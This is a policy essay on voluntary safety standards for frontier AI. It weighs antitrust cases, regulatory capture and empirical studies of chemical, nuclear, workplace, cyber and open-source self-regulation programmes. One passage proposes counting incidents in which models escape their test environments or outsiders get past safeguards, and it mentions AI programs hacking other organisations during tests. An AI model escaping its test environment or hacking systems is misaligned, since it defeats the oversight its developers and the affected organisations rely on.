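In Lerner and Tirole's analysis, regulation could not improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation of attractive ones did harm, so they did not conclude that governments should step in. However, their basic model counts only the gains of sponsors and users. It leaves out harm to third parties, such as people killed in an attack that someone planned with a product the victims never used. A bank choosing a loan assistant will look for a certifier that is strict about lending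 errors, and may not mind if it is lenient about biological weapons.

The best reply to the criticism is that buyers and insurers sometimes reward strict standards. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of American wiring rules. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not comply with the code, and private laboratories normally would not approve products that fell short of it. The association revises the code every three years, so it can raise requirements that were set low.

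Insurers care about wiring because they pay when an insured building burns down. They would pay only a small part of the cost of an AI catastrophe, so this reply is much stronger for everyday failures. Raising a low minimum also requires votes from companies that may not want to do more. Appia's members could make this easier by writing several levels from the start. The first might require two weeks of testing and the third ten weeks. A government that wanted more than the minimum could then ask for the third level without waiting for a new vote.

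### A boiler valve and a plastic pipe

A developer that already tests for ten weeks might be happy with a ten-week minimum, because only its rivals would have to slow down. Members of standards bodies have used safety rules against competitors before, and two such disputes reached the US Supreme Court.

The first concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, which keeps the boiler from overheating or exploding. McDonnell & Miller had dominated this market for decades. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

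John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer. Hardin avoided showing the answer to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial", and an ASME employee signed it without checking it.

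The answer warned that with a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level. The warning was unsound, because a device placed high enough on the boiler could wait a little and still cut off the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. ASME later investigated and cleared its officials, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. That came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

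The court ruled six to three that ASME was liable, even though James and Hardin had not acted for its benefit. Customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and ASME was in the best position to prevent the abuse. After a second trial on damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

In the second dispute, steel companies packed a meeting with voters to keep a rival product out of the electrical code. Nearly all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building, was steel when Indian Head began selling a plastic version in 1980. One of the fire association's expert panels agreed to add plastic conduit to the code, subject to a majority vote at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, including the wife of an Allied sales director.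 The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders directed the voters by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The jury also found that Allied acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The association allowed plastic conduit in buildings under three storeys in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987.

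### What antitrust law protects

Antitrust law gives standards bodies some protection. Courts usually judge their decisions under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits instead of treating every agreement among competitors as illegal. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedures keep interested companies from biasing the result.

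Companies that jointly lobby the government have much stronger protection. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case, they are generally immune from antitrust claims over the laws they obtain. Allied argued that this covered its campaign, because so many governments copied the electrical code into law. The court disagreed by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association any official authority and some of the people voting on its code stood to profit from the result.

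Since 2004, a federal law has also let standards bodies limit their damages to the actual loss, instead of triple that amount, if they notify the government of their work. To qualify, a body needs procedures with the openness, balance and due process that Circular A-119 describes. Appia might find balance the hardest to demonstrate. The law does not protect the companies taking part, so it would not have helped Allied.

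OpenUSD's attendance requirement and limit of one vote per company would block Allied's tactic, but they offer less protection against what happened to Hydrolevel. Any specification will leave questions about its meaning, and whoever answers them can favour one product over another. If Appia adopts similar rules, it should also keep people from interpreting requirements that affect their employer's competitors, or at least make them share the question and their answer with the whole group.

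### Open-weight and smaller developers

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A specification could easily include rules that these "open-weight" developers can't follow. Suppose it required a developer to cut off any user within an hour of discovering serious misuse. OpenAI could do this by closing an account, but an open-weight developer has no way to take back a model that people have already downloaded. The rule might be sensible, since misuse is harder to stop once the weights are public. It would also remove free models that compete with the companies that sell access. As with the plastic pipe, a genuine safety concern and a commercial motive can support the same rule, and outsiders may be unable to tell which one decided the vote.

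When the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI became public in September 2026, some people in the industry worried that the authority would create a new barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers to help write the standards, according to 华尔街见闻. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, which would spare them some expense at first. But the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, so these developers could later face tests that their competitors had designed.

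Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see the two companies' calls for pacing and international standards as partly an attempt to entrench themselves. Mills also describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs sharing information about threats. The exemption presumably wouldn't protect an agreement to keep a rival's model off the market.

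Open membership partly protects small developers, because those that join can learn of a harmful requirement before it is adopted and argue against it. But they still have to pay someone to attend the meetings, and they may be outvoted.

Basing duties on a developer's size addresses the cost more directly. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue 0.025% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $20 million 25%. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue, where the same audit would cost at most 1%. A revenue threshold works well for paperwork but badly for severe risks, because a company with few customers can still release a dangerous model. Testing duties for severe risks should instead depend on what the model can do, and larger members or a government could help pay for smaller developers' tests.

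### Does self-regulation delay laws?

Legislators have limited time, and they may drop a problem that an industry appears to be handling. That gives companies a reason to offer a modest standard to avoid a stricter law. According to 华尔街见闻, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

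Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was probably the best-known critic of self-regulation in 2026. In an August interview with The New York Times, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he was astonished by the voluntary measures that the White House and industry leaders were developing. "Self-regulation on ..." he asked. "No, thanks!" He wanted mandatory reviews of any AI system that people could use to design molecules for a pandemic. He conceded that, as a former Microsoft chief executive with a history of antitrust trouble, he might be a flawed messenger. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he also proposed new national institutions and an international organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspections and aviation regulation.

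A month later, Gates told NBC that safeguards and monitoring had "to be a required thing" and called on Congress to legislate. "No one thinks self-regulation is enough," he added, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since President Trump had dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax" and opponents of regulation argued that restrictions would give China the advantage.

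Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, made the same criticism but was less enthusiastic about the alternative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* that Clegg told a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September that voluntary action by the labs was "not going to work". He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody, though not necessarily tests before release. He also called the EU's AI Act "a dog's dinner", because lawmakers had added generative AI to a bill they drafted before ChatGPT existed.

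Some supporters of industry-led governance want more than self-regulation. Hassabis's plan, covered by Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, would go far beyond voluntary promises. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closer to defending self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono considers the White House accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

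The events of 2026 only partly support the critics. According to Stan, the three labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, and planned one without it after the draft executive order stalled. So the private plan did not block the public one. But 华尔街见闻 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. In effect, officials were using the prospect of a private agreement as a reason to wait.

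Other governments did not wait for industry to set standards. On 22 September, a week after OpenAI confirmed its work on shared standards, the Dutch government published a joint call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Members of Congress also kept proposing laws after the accord. None has passed, and nobody can know whether one would have passed without the companies' promises.

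Private standards can also make laws easier to pass, because legislators can cite an existing document instead of writing hundreds of technical requirements. By the time of the *Hydrolevel* case, 46 states had adopted ASME's boiler code. Many state and local governments adopted the electrical code with little or no change. An AI law could similarly cite an Appia specification on how to record a test.

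A legislature that copies a weak industry specification makes the weak rule compulsory and may then consider the matter settled. Article 41 of the EU's AI Act guards against this by letting the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. An American law could set a similar deadline. Companies would then have a reason to write something the regulator would accept, because otherwise they could be held to a text they didn't control.

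### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a specification requires safeguards to block 99% of requests for help with a weapon. If people make 100,000 such requests in a year, 1,000 will get through. At 99.9%, only 100 will, but the stricter filter will probably also refuse more harmless questions from chemistry students. Choosing the threshold is partly a decision about how much danger the public should accept for a more convenient product. Engineers have no special authority to make that decision, but a working group might treat the choice as a purely technical one about filter settings.

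Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has been open about making this trade. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to decide this, and that a handful of executives and officials are making such choices in private. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The poll is good evidence that people want the government involved, but a working group can't use it to determine whether they would choose 99% or 99.9%.

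Companies are well represented in the official European process too. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 members of Joint Technical Committee 21 came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. The committee's standards will help determine, for example, how much bias a hiring tool can show before it breaks EU law. The count is an imperfect measure of technology companies' influence, because consultants do not necessarily work for them, national standards bodies cast the formal votes, and membership alone does not show whose arguments won. Still, it suggests that sending a draft from Appia to an official committee would not remove the companies' influence.

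Private bodies are often more one-sided than that. Of the standards bodies that Chiao and colleagues studied, 57% admitted only corporations.

A government could answer much of this criticism by setting the level of risk itself and leaving the test methods to industry. American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Engineering societies, including ASME, later wrote standards for calculating the risk of a reactor accident, which help show whether a plant meets that goal.

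This division would be harder to maintain for AI, because the choice of method can greatly change the result. Suppose a government decided that a model must not raise a beginner's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by more than one percentage point. Companies could pass by designing a study that gave beginners only two days with the model, even if the same beginners might have succeeded in two months. They could also choose a small token budget or a clumsy harness. A government that leaves the methods to industry therefore needs its own experts who can repeat some tests under harsher conditions and reject a method that makes models look safer than they are.

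## Have voluntary standards made other industries safer?

Chemical companies and nuclear operators adopted voluntary safety programmes decades before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to check whether pollution and accidents fell. Some programmes seem to have helped, and at least one may have made pollution worse. The studies often disagree because the companies that choose to join differ from those that don't.

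### How selection misleads

Suppose an industry has 1,000 careful plants, of which 1% have a serious accident each year, and 1,000 careless plants, of which 4% do. A safety programme attracts 800 of the careful plants and 200 of the careless ones, but doesn't change any plant's risk of an accident. Its 1,000 members will have 16 accidents a year and the 1,000 non-members will have 34, so the programme will appear to cut accidents by more than half.

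Selection can also hide a real benefit. Careless companies may be more likely to join because they have reputations to repair. If 800 careless plants and 200 careful ones join, and the programme halves their accidents, members will still have 17 accidents a year and non-members 16, so the programme will look useless.

Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same plants over time and comparing how much each group changes. They can also use an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join a programme without directly changing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Researchers could use that pressure to estimate how joining affected pollution in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow would copy the New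 Jersey improvements in Louisiana whether or not it joined.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry's main association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to follow its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not limit how much pollution a company could release. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

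Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict. Companies with higher emissions than predicted were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That test depended on the few companies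 that joined or left during the study. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, but it gives no sign that the programme helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the same period. The association could have cited this drop, but its programme may not have caused it. Lenox attributed the drop mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

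*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. To correct for companies choosing whether to join, it used instrumental variables, including the characteristics of a company's other plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase would have offset about four years of reductions.

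The exact figure is less certain than it looks. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. They found increases of 7% to 9% in several versions of the analysis and no significant change in others. None of the main estimates showed the reduction that the programme had promised.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme might increase pollution because membership can work as a "smoke screen". Good and bad companies look alike from outside, so the bad ones come under less pressure. The programme also seems to have protected reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up the programme. Members could benefit from this protection without reducing their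 emissions.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same programme probably did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the programme reduced accidents at member plants, even though members had more accidents than non-members. Their slides on *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 non-member plants. But more dangerous plants were more likely to join. After correcting for this, they estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme.

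This result depends heavily on the method. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, the benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching corrects only for differences researchers can measure, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The data also included only 304 accidents, and the main estimate passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance.

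The slides give a plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution. Preventing accidents saves companies money on insurance and lawsuits, workers have an obvious interest in their own safety, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Reducing pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, and the company may earn nothing from it. A voluntary programme may therefore be good at reminding companies to do what already benefits them.

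### What changed when certification arrived

For years, outsiders had trouble checking what members did. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine, based on percentages in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to provide the information.

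From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party and renew it every three years, a change many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no detectable average effect on emissions.

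Accidents did not measurably change either, according to a study of 1,136 plants over the same period (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. In their earlier paper, Li and colleagues suggest that plants already had good reasons to follow the safety requirements, so certification added little.

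The emissions result is more discouraging, since the programme had performed badly on pollution and had more room to improve. One likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management systems. A certifier can confirm that a company sets targets and reviews them every year, even if the targets are easy.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. It is the most admired example of industry self-regulation, and its inspections are much more demanding than anything in Responsible Care.

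In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for oil drilling and described how its inspections worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loans from the industry, and the rest came from other operators for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more weeks on the report.

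INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner that followed, INPO praised only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former senior manager compared to an Academy Award.

The operators' mutual insurer also charged lower premiums for the sites with the best grades. It required operators to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left INPO.

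INPO gained this authority over time. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. Its best-known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where from 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO's concerns prompted the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut the plant. An industry panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

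INPO and the NRC still depend on each other. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly. But if it learns that an operator has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC knows, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO can also suspend an uncooperative member.

### How much did INPO achieve?

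By 2011 the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of what it had been. According to INPO, performance was still near record levels at the end of 2024, despite a recent rise in emergency shutdowns.

Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with the same reactors.

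Ownership may also have affected safety. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent power producers, which lose revenue whenever a reactor stops. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections alone would not explain the difference. Hausman reported fewer fires, malfunctions and serious enforcement actions in an article for LSE (2014), but noted that the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

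Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of this work after correcting problems with the data and methods, and found much smaller and less significant effects. Researchers can therefore disagree about the effect of a clear change at about half of the country's reactors, even with years of official safety records. They have much less evidence for measuring INPO's effect on all of the reactors.

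The Peach Bottom case is better evidence of INPO's influence than the national trend, because the sequence of inspections, warnings and dismissals is known. It shows that INPO could help force change at one bad plant. But the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether industry funding compromises its judgment.

### Certificates for workplace safety and pollution

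OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing workplace safety, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018. An independent certifier checked whether a company identified hazards, trained its staff and corrected problems. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel compared certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones, using injury data that employers reported to the government. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to obtain a certificate, but certification also seemed to reduce injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Some of that reduction could reflect how employers recorded injuries.

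ISO 14001 is an environmental standard that, like Responsible Care, requires a management system but sets no limit on pollution. In a research review, Li and colleagues cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), in which certified plants improved their environmental performance. Toffel found a stronger effect among early adopters, possibly because later adopters wanted the certificate more than the improvement. Arimura and colleagues (2008) found that certification also reduced waste and the use of natural resources.

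These results are more encouraging than those for Responsible Care, but selection may explain part of them. King and Lenox found in 2001 that plants certified under ISO 9000, the quality management standard, also polluted less. Better quality control might reduce waste, or well-run plants might be more likely to get certified.

Researchers can also disagree about a single programme, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50, which asked companies to reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Several studies found that it worked, while others found little or no effect.

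### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common internet attacks. It requires five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers. The government requires certification for some of its contracts.

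Researchers at Lancaster University tested the controls against known vulnerabilities in small companies' networks and found that they stopped or weakened most attacks. This is good evidence that the controls work, but it does not show whether certified organisations keep them in place all year.

The government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But it owns the scheme and wants more organisations to join, and the figure doesn't adjust for other differences between organisations that get certified and those that don't. Certified organisations may also train their staff better and keep better backups. The government also commissioned an evaluation, published in 2024, which relied largely on surveys and interviews. Participants can say whether they feel safer, but they may not know about attacks they failed to detect.

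### Four features compared

| Programme | Measurable outcomes | Independent checks | Penalties | Regulator in reserve | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes: toxic releases and serious accidents | No, though peers carried out reviews from 1996 | Expulsion, apparently unused | Enforced the law, but not the codes | More pollution, probably fewer accidents |
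| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Yes | Expulsion | As before | No detectable change from certification |
| INPO | Yes: shutdowns, accidents and radiation doses | Partly: inspectors work for INPO or other operators | Higher premiums, pressure on executives, suspension | Yes, and INPO must see that violations reach it | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
| OHSAS 18001 | Yes: injuries | Yes | Loss of certificate | Enforced the law, but not the standard | About 20% fewer injuries |
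| ISO 14001 | Yes: emissions and waste | Yes | Loss of certificate | Enforces the law, but not the standard | Some improvement, mainly among early adopters |
| Cyber Essentials | Partly, since many attacks go unnoticed | Limited at the basic level, stronger for Plus | Loss of certificate and of some government contracts | Can fine organisations for some data breaches | Fewer insurance claims, with selection uncorrected |

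Independent checks do not guarantee success, since certification made no measurable difference to Responsible Care. They may not be essential either, because the programme seems to have reduced accidents before it introduced them. INPO, which has the strongest combination of penalties and a regulator, also saw the largest improvement. King and Lenox contrasted it with Responsible Care and similarly suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes also have a forum for changing their rules.

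This is a reasonable reading of the cases, but they cannot prove it. Four features that are either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only six rows, two of which describe the same programme. The industries also differ in other ways, such as how much a company gains from being safe. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King says that "we don’t know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

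Some conspicuous failures of voluntary oversight also support having a regulator ready to step in. The oil spill commission describes how American electric utilities followed a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash after political opposition had blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme for supervising investment banks, which its chairman called "fundamentally flawed". These cases show that voluntary oversight can fail badly without a regulator behind it, but the oil spill commission chose them as warnings, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails.

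### What frontier AI has

Frontier AI is weakest on measurable outcomes, at least for the most severe harms. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a standard would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 37% without the standard (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 61% with it (0.995¹⁰⁰). Someone who initially thought the standard was equally likely to work or do nothing should be only 62% confident that it works after ten years without a catastrophe. The Responsible Care study covered 304 accidents, and its estimate of the effect was still imprecise.

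AI products also change too fast for an inspection schedule like INPO's. American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, so an inspector who returns after two years can make a fair comparison. An AI developer may have replaced its leading model several times by then. The oil spill commission had a similar concern about drilling, where companies keep moving to new places and adopting new technology.

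The White House accord and the Illinois law are introducing independent checks. If auditors check only that a developer has a safety framework and follows it, the audits may have no more effect on risk than Responsible Care certification had on emissions.

The EU can fall back on the European Commission, which can fine developers. The United States has no agency that oversees frontier AI safety as the NRC oversees reactors, and Appia has announced no penalties of its own.

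Frontier developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few of them, and an accident at one could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect them all. Their chief executives could meet every year and hear each other's grades. But INPO's members had regulated prices and mostly did not compete when they founded it, whereas AI developers compete fiercely and might not let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model. INPO says its members have kept sharing safety information even where they now compete for customers, so competition may not rule out a similar arrangement among AI developers.

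A body like INPO would also need some distance from lobbying. The oil spill commission insisted that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, should not run a safety institute for drilling. INPO is a charity under American tax law and does not campaign for nuclear power. Appia's hosts are trade associations under the same law. They can still run a good safety programme, but their status makes it harder to convince the public that they are doing so.

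Because catastrophes are rare, developers could measure warning signs instead, much as INPO tracks emergency shutdowns rather than waiting for meltdowns. They could count how often models escape their test environments or outsiders get past their safeguards. AI programs have hacked other organisations during tests, which suggests that there would be incidents to count. But the most careful developer might report the most incidents because it looks hardest. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies, whose emissions could have looked higher because the companies measured them more accurately. A shared specification could reduce this problem by defining an incident and requiring every developer to look for incidents in the same way.

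## What does the record of AI and open-source software show?

Open-source software is the closest precedent for Appia. The Linux Foundation has hosted security work funded by technology companies since 2014, and researchers can inspect the results because the code is public. Much of the time, they have measured adoption (how many projects take up a practice) or compliance (whether projects carry it out properly). They know less about outcomes, such as whether the software has fewer flaws or developers fix them sooner.

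### From Heartbleed to the Open Source Security Foundation

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts internet traffic. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private keys and passwords remotely. It affected an estimated 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites (Walden 2020, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*). At the time, OpenSSL had no full-time developers and no policy for handling vulnerabilities, and it received about $2,000 a year in donations.

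Seventeen days later, the Linux Foundation and twelve technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) describes it as a multi-million dollar fund for open-source projects that the internet depends on. Within five more weeks it had an advisory board that included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the law professor Eben Moglen (Linux Foundation, 2014). After almost six months, Appia does not appear to have named its advisers.

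The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit. It also created a badge for projects that meet 66 criteria, such as publishing a way to report vulnerabilities. OpenSSL met 62% of the criteria before Heartbleed and earned the badge in February 2016. Walden counted the vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL before and after these changes.

| Period | Reported vulnerabilities per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
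|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

The number of vulnerabilities found in OpenSSL rose after 2014 because people had started looking for flaws, not because the software had become far more dangerous. Only 5 of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The later drop to 7.3 a year is not clear evidence of improvement, because the average in the four years just before Heartbleed was 7.0. Lower severity, simpler code and more than three times as many automated tests are better evidence.

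The badge may have contributed little to this. Money, public attention and new developers all arrived at about the same time, and Walden studied only one project. The initiative also paid people to repair the code, whereas Appia plans to publish criteria. A small company that can't afford to meet those criteria would need help from elsewhere.

In August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative with a similar coalition run by GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The Linux Foundation's *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020) names Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft among the founding members of OpenSSF's governing board. OpenSSF now maintains tools and specifications that thousands of projects could use, so researchers have much more to study than a single badge.

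### Do projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

OpenSSF's Scorecard program checks whether a project follows 18 security practices. It rates each practice from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average (*OpenSSF Scorecard*, 2022). For example, reviewing new code before accepting it counts three times as much as having a licence.

The first results were discouraging. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for shared JavaScript and Python code. Each additional point on the Scorecard was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. But the score explained only 4% of the variation, and the analysis did not account for popularity, which matters because a package with millions of users has more people looking for its flaws. The sample also excluded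 packages with no reported vulnerabilities, including any that good practices had kept free of them.

A much larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It counted the vulnerabilities still open in 146,951 npm packages and in the other software each package used. Packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities, even among packages of similar age, size and popularity.

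This result may be partly circular. One of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether a project has open vulnerabilities, and the total score in the study seems to include it. A package with no open vulnerabilities gets 10 on that check, and one with ten gets 0. At Scorecard's published weights, this difference alone would change the total by roughly one point, which is a lot when 90% of the packages scored 3.6 or less.

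Higher scores did not clearly go with faster repairs. In Zahan and Williams's data on about 22,000 packages, developers kept using a vulnerable component for an average of almost three years after a fixed version came out. Packages with higher scores took longer in the matched comparison, apparently by about 75 days, although a simpler analysis had suggested they were faster. Among larger, newer projects with many contributors, those that scored well did repair faster. Small, old projects that scored well were slower, perhaps because the practices took up time that their few developers needed for repairs.

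The two studies together give moderate evidence that projects with good practices have fewer open flaws, but little evidence that they fix flaws faster. A bank that cares about repair times should therefore ask its supplier for them instead of relying on a score. Many projects have also barely begun to adopt these practices. About three-quarters of the npm packages scored zero for code review.

### Signatures and build records

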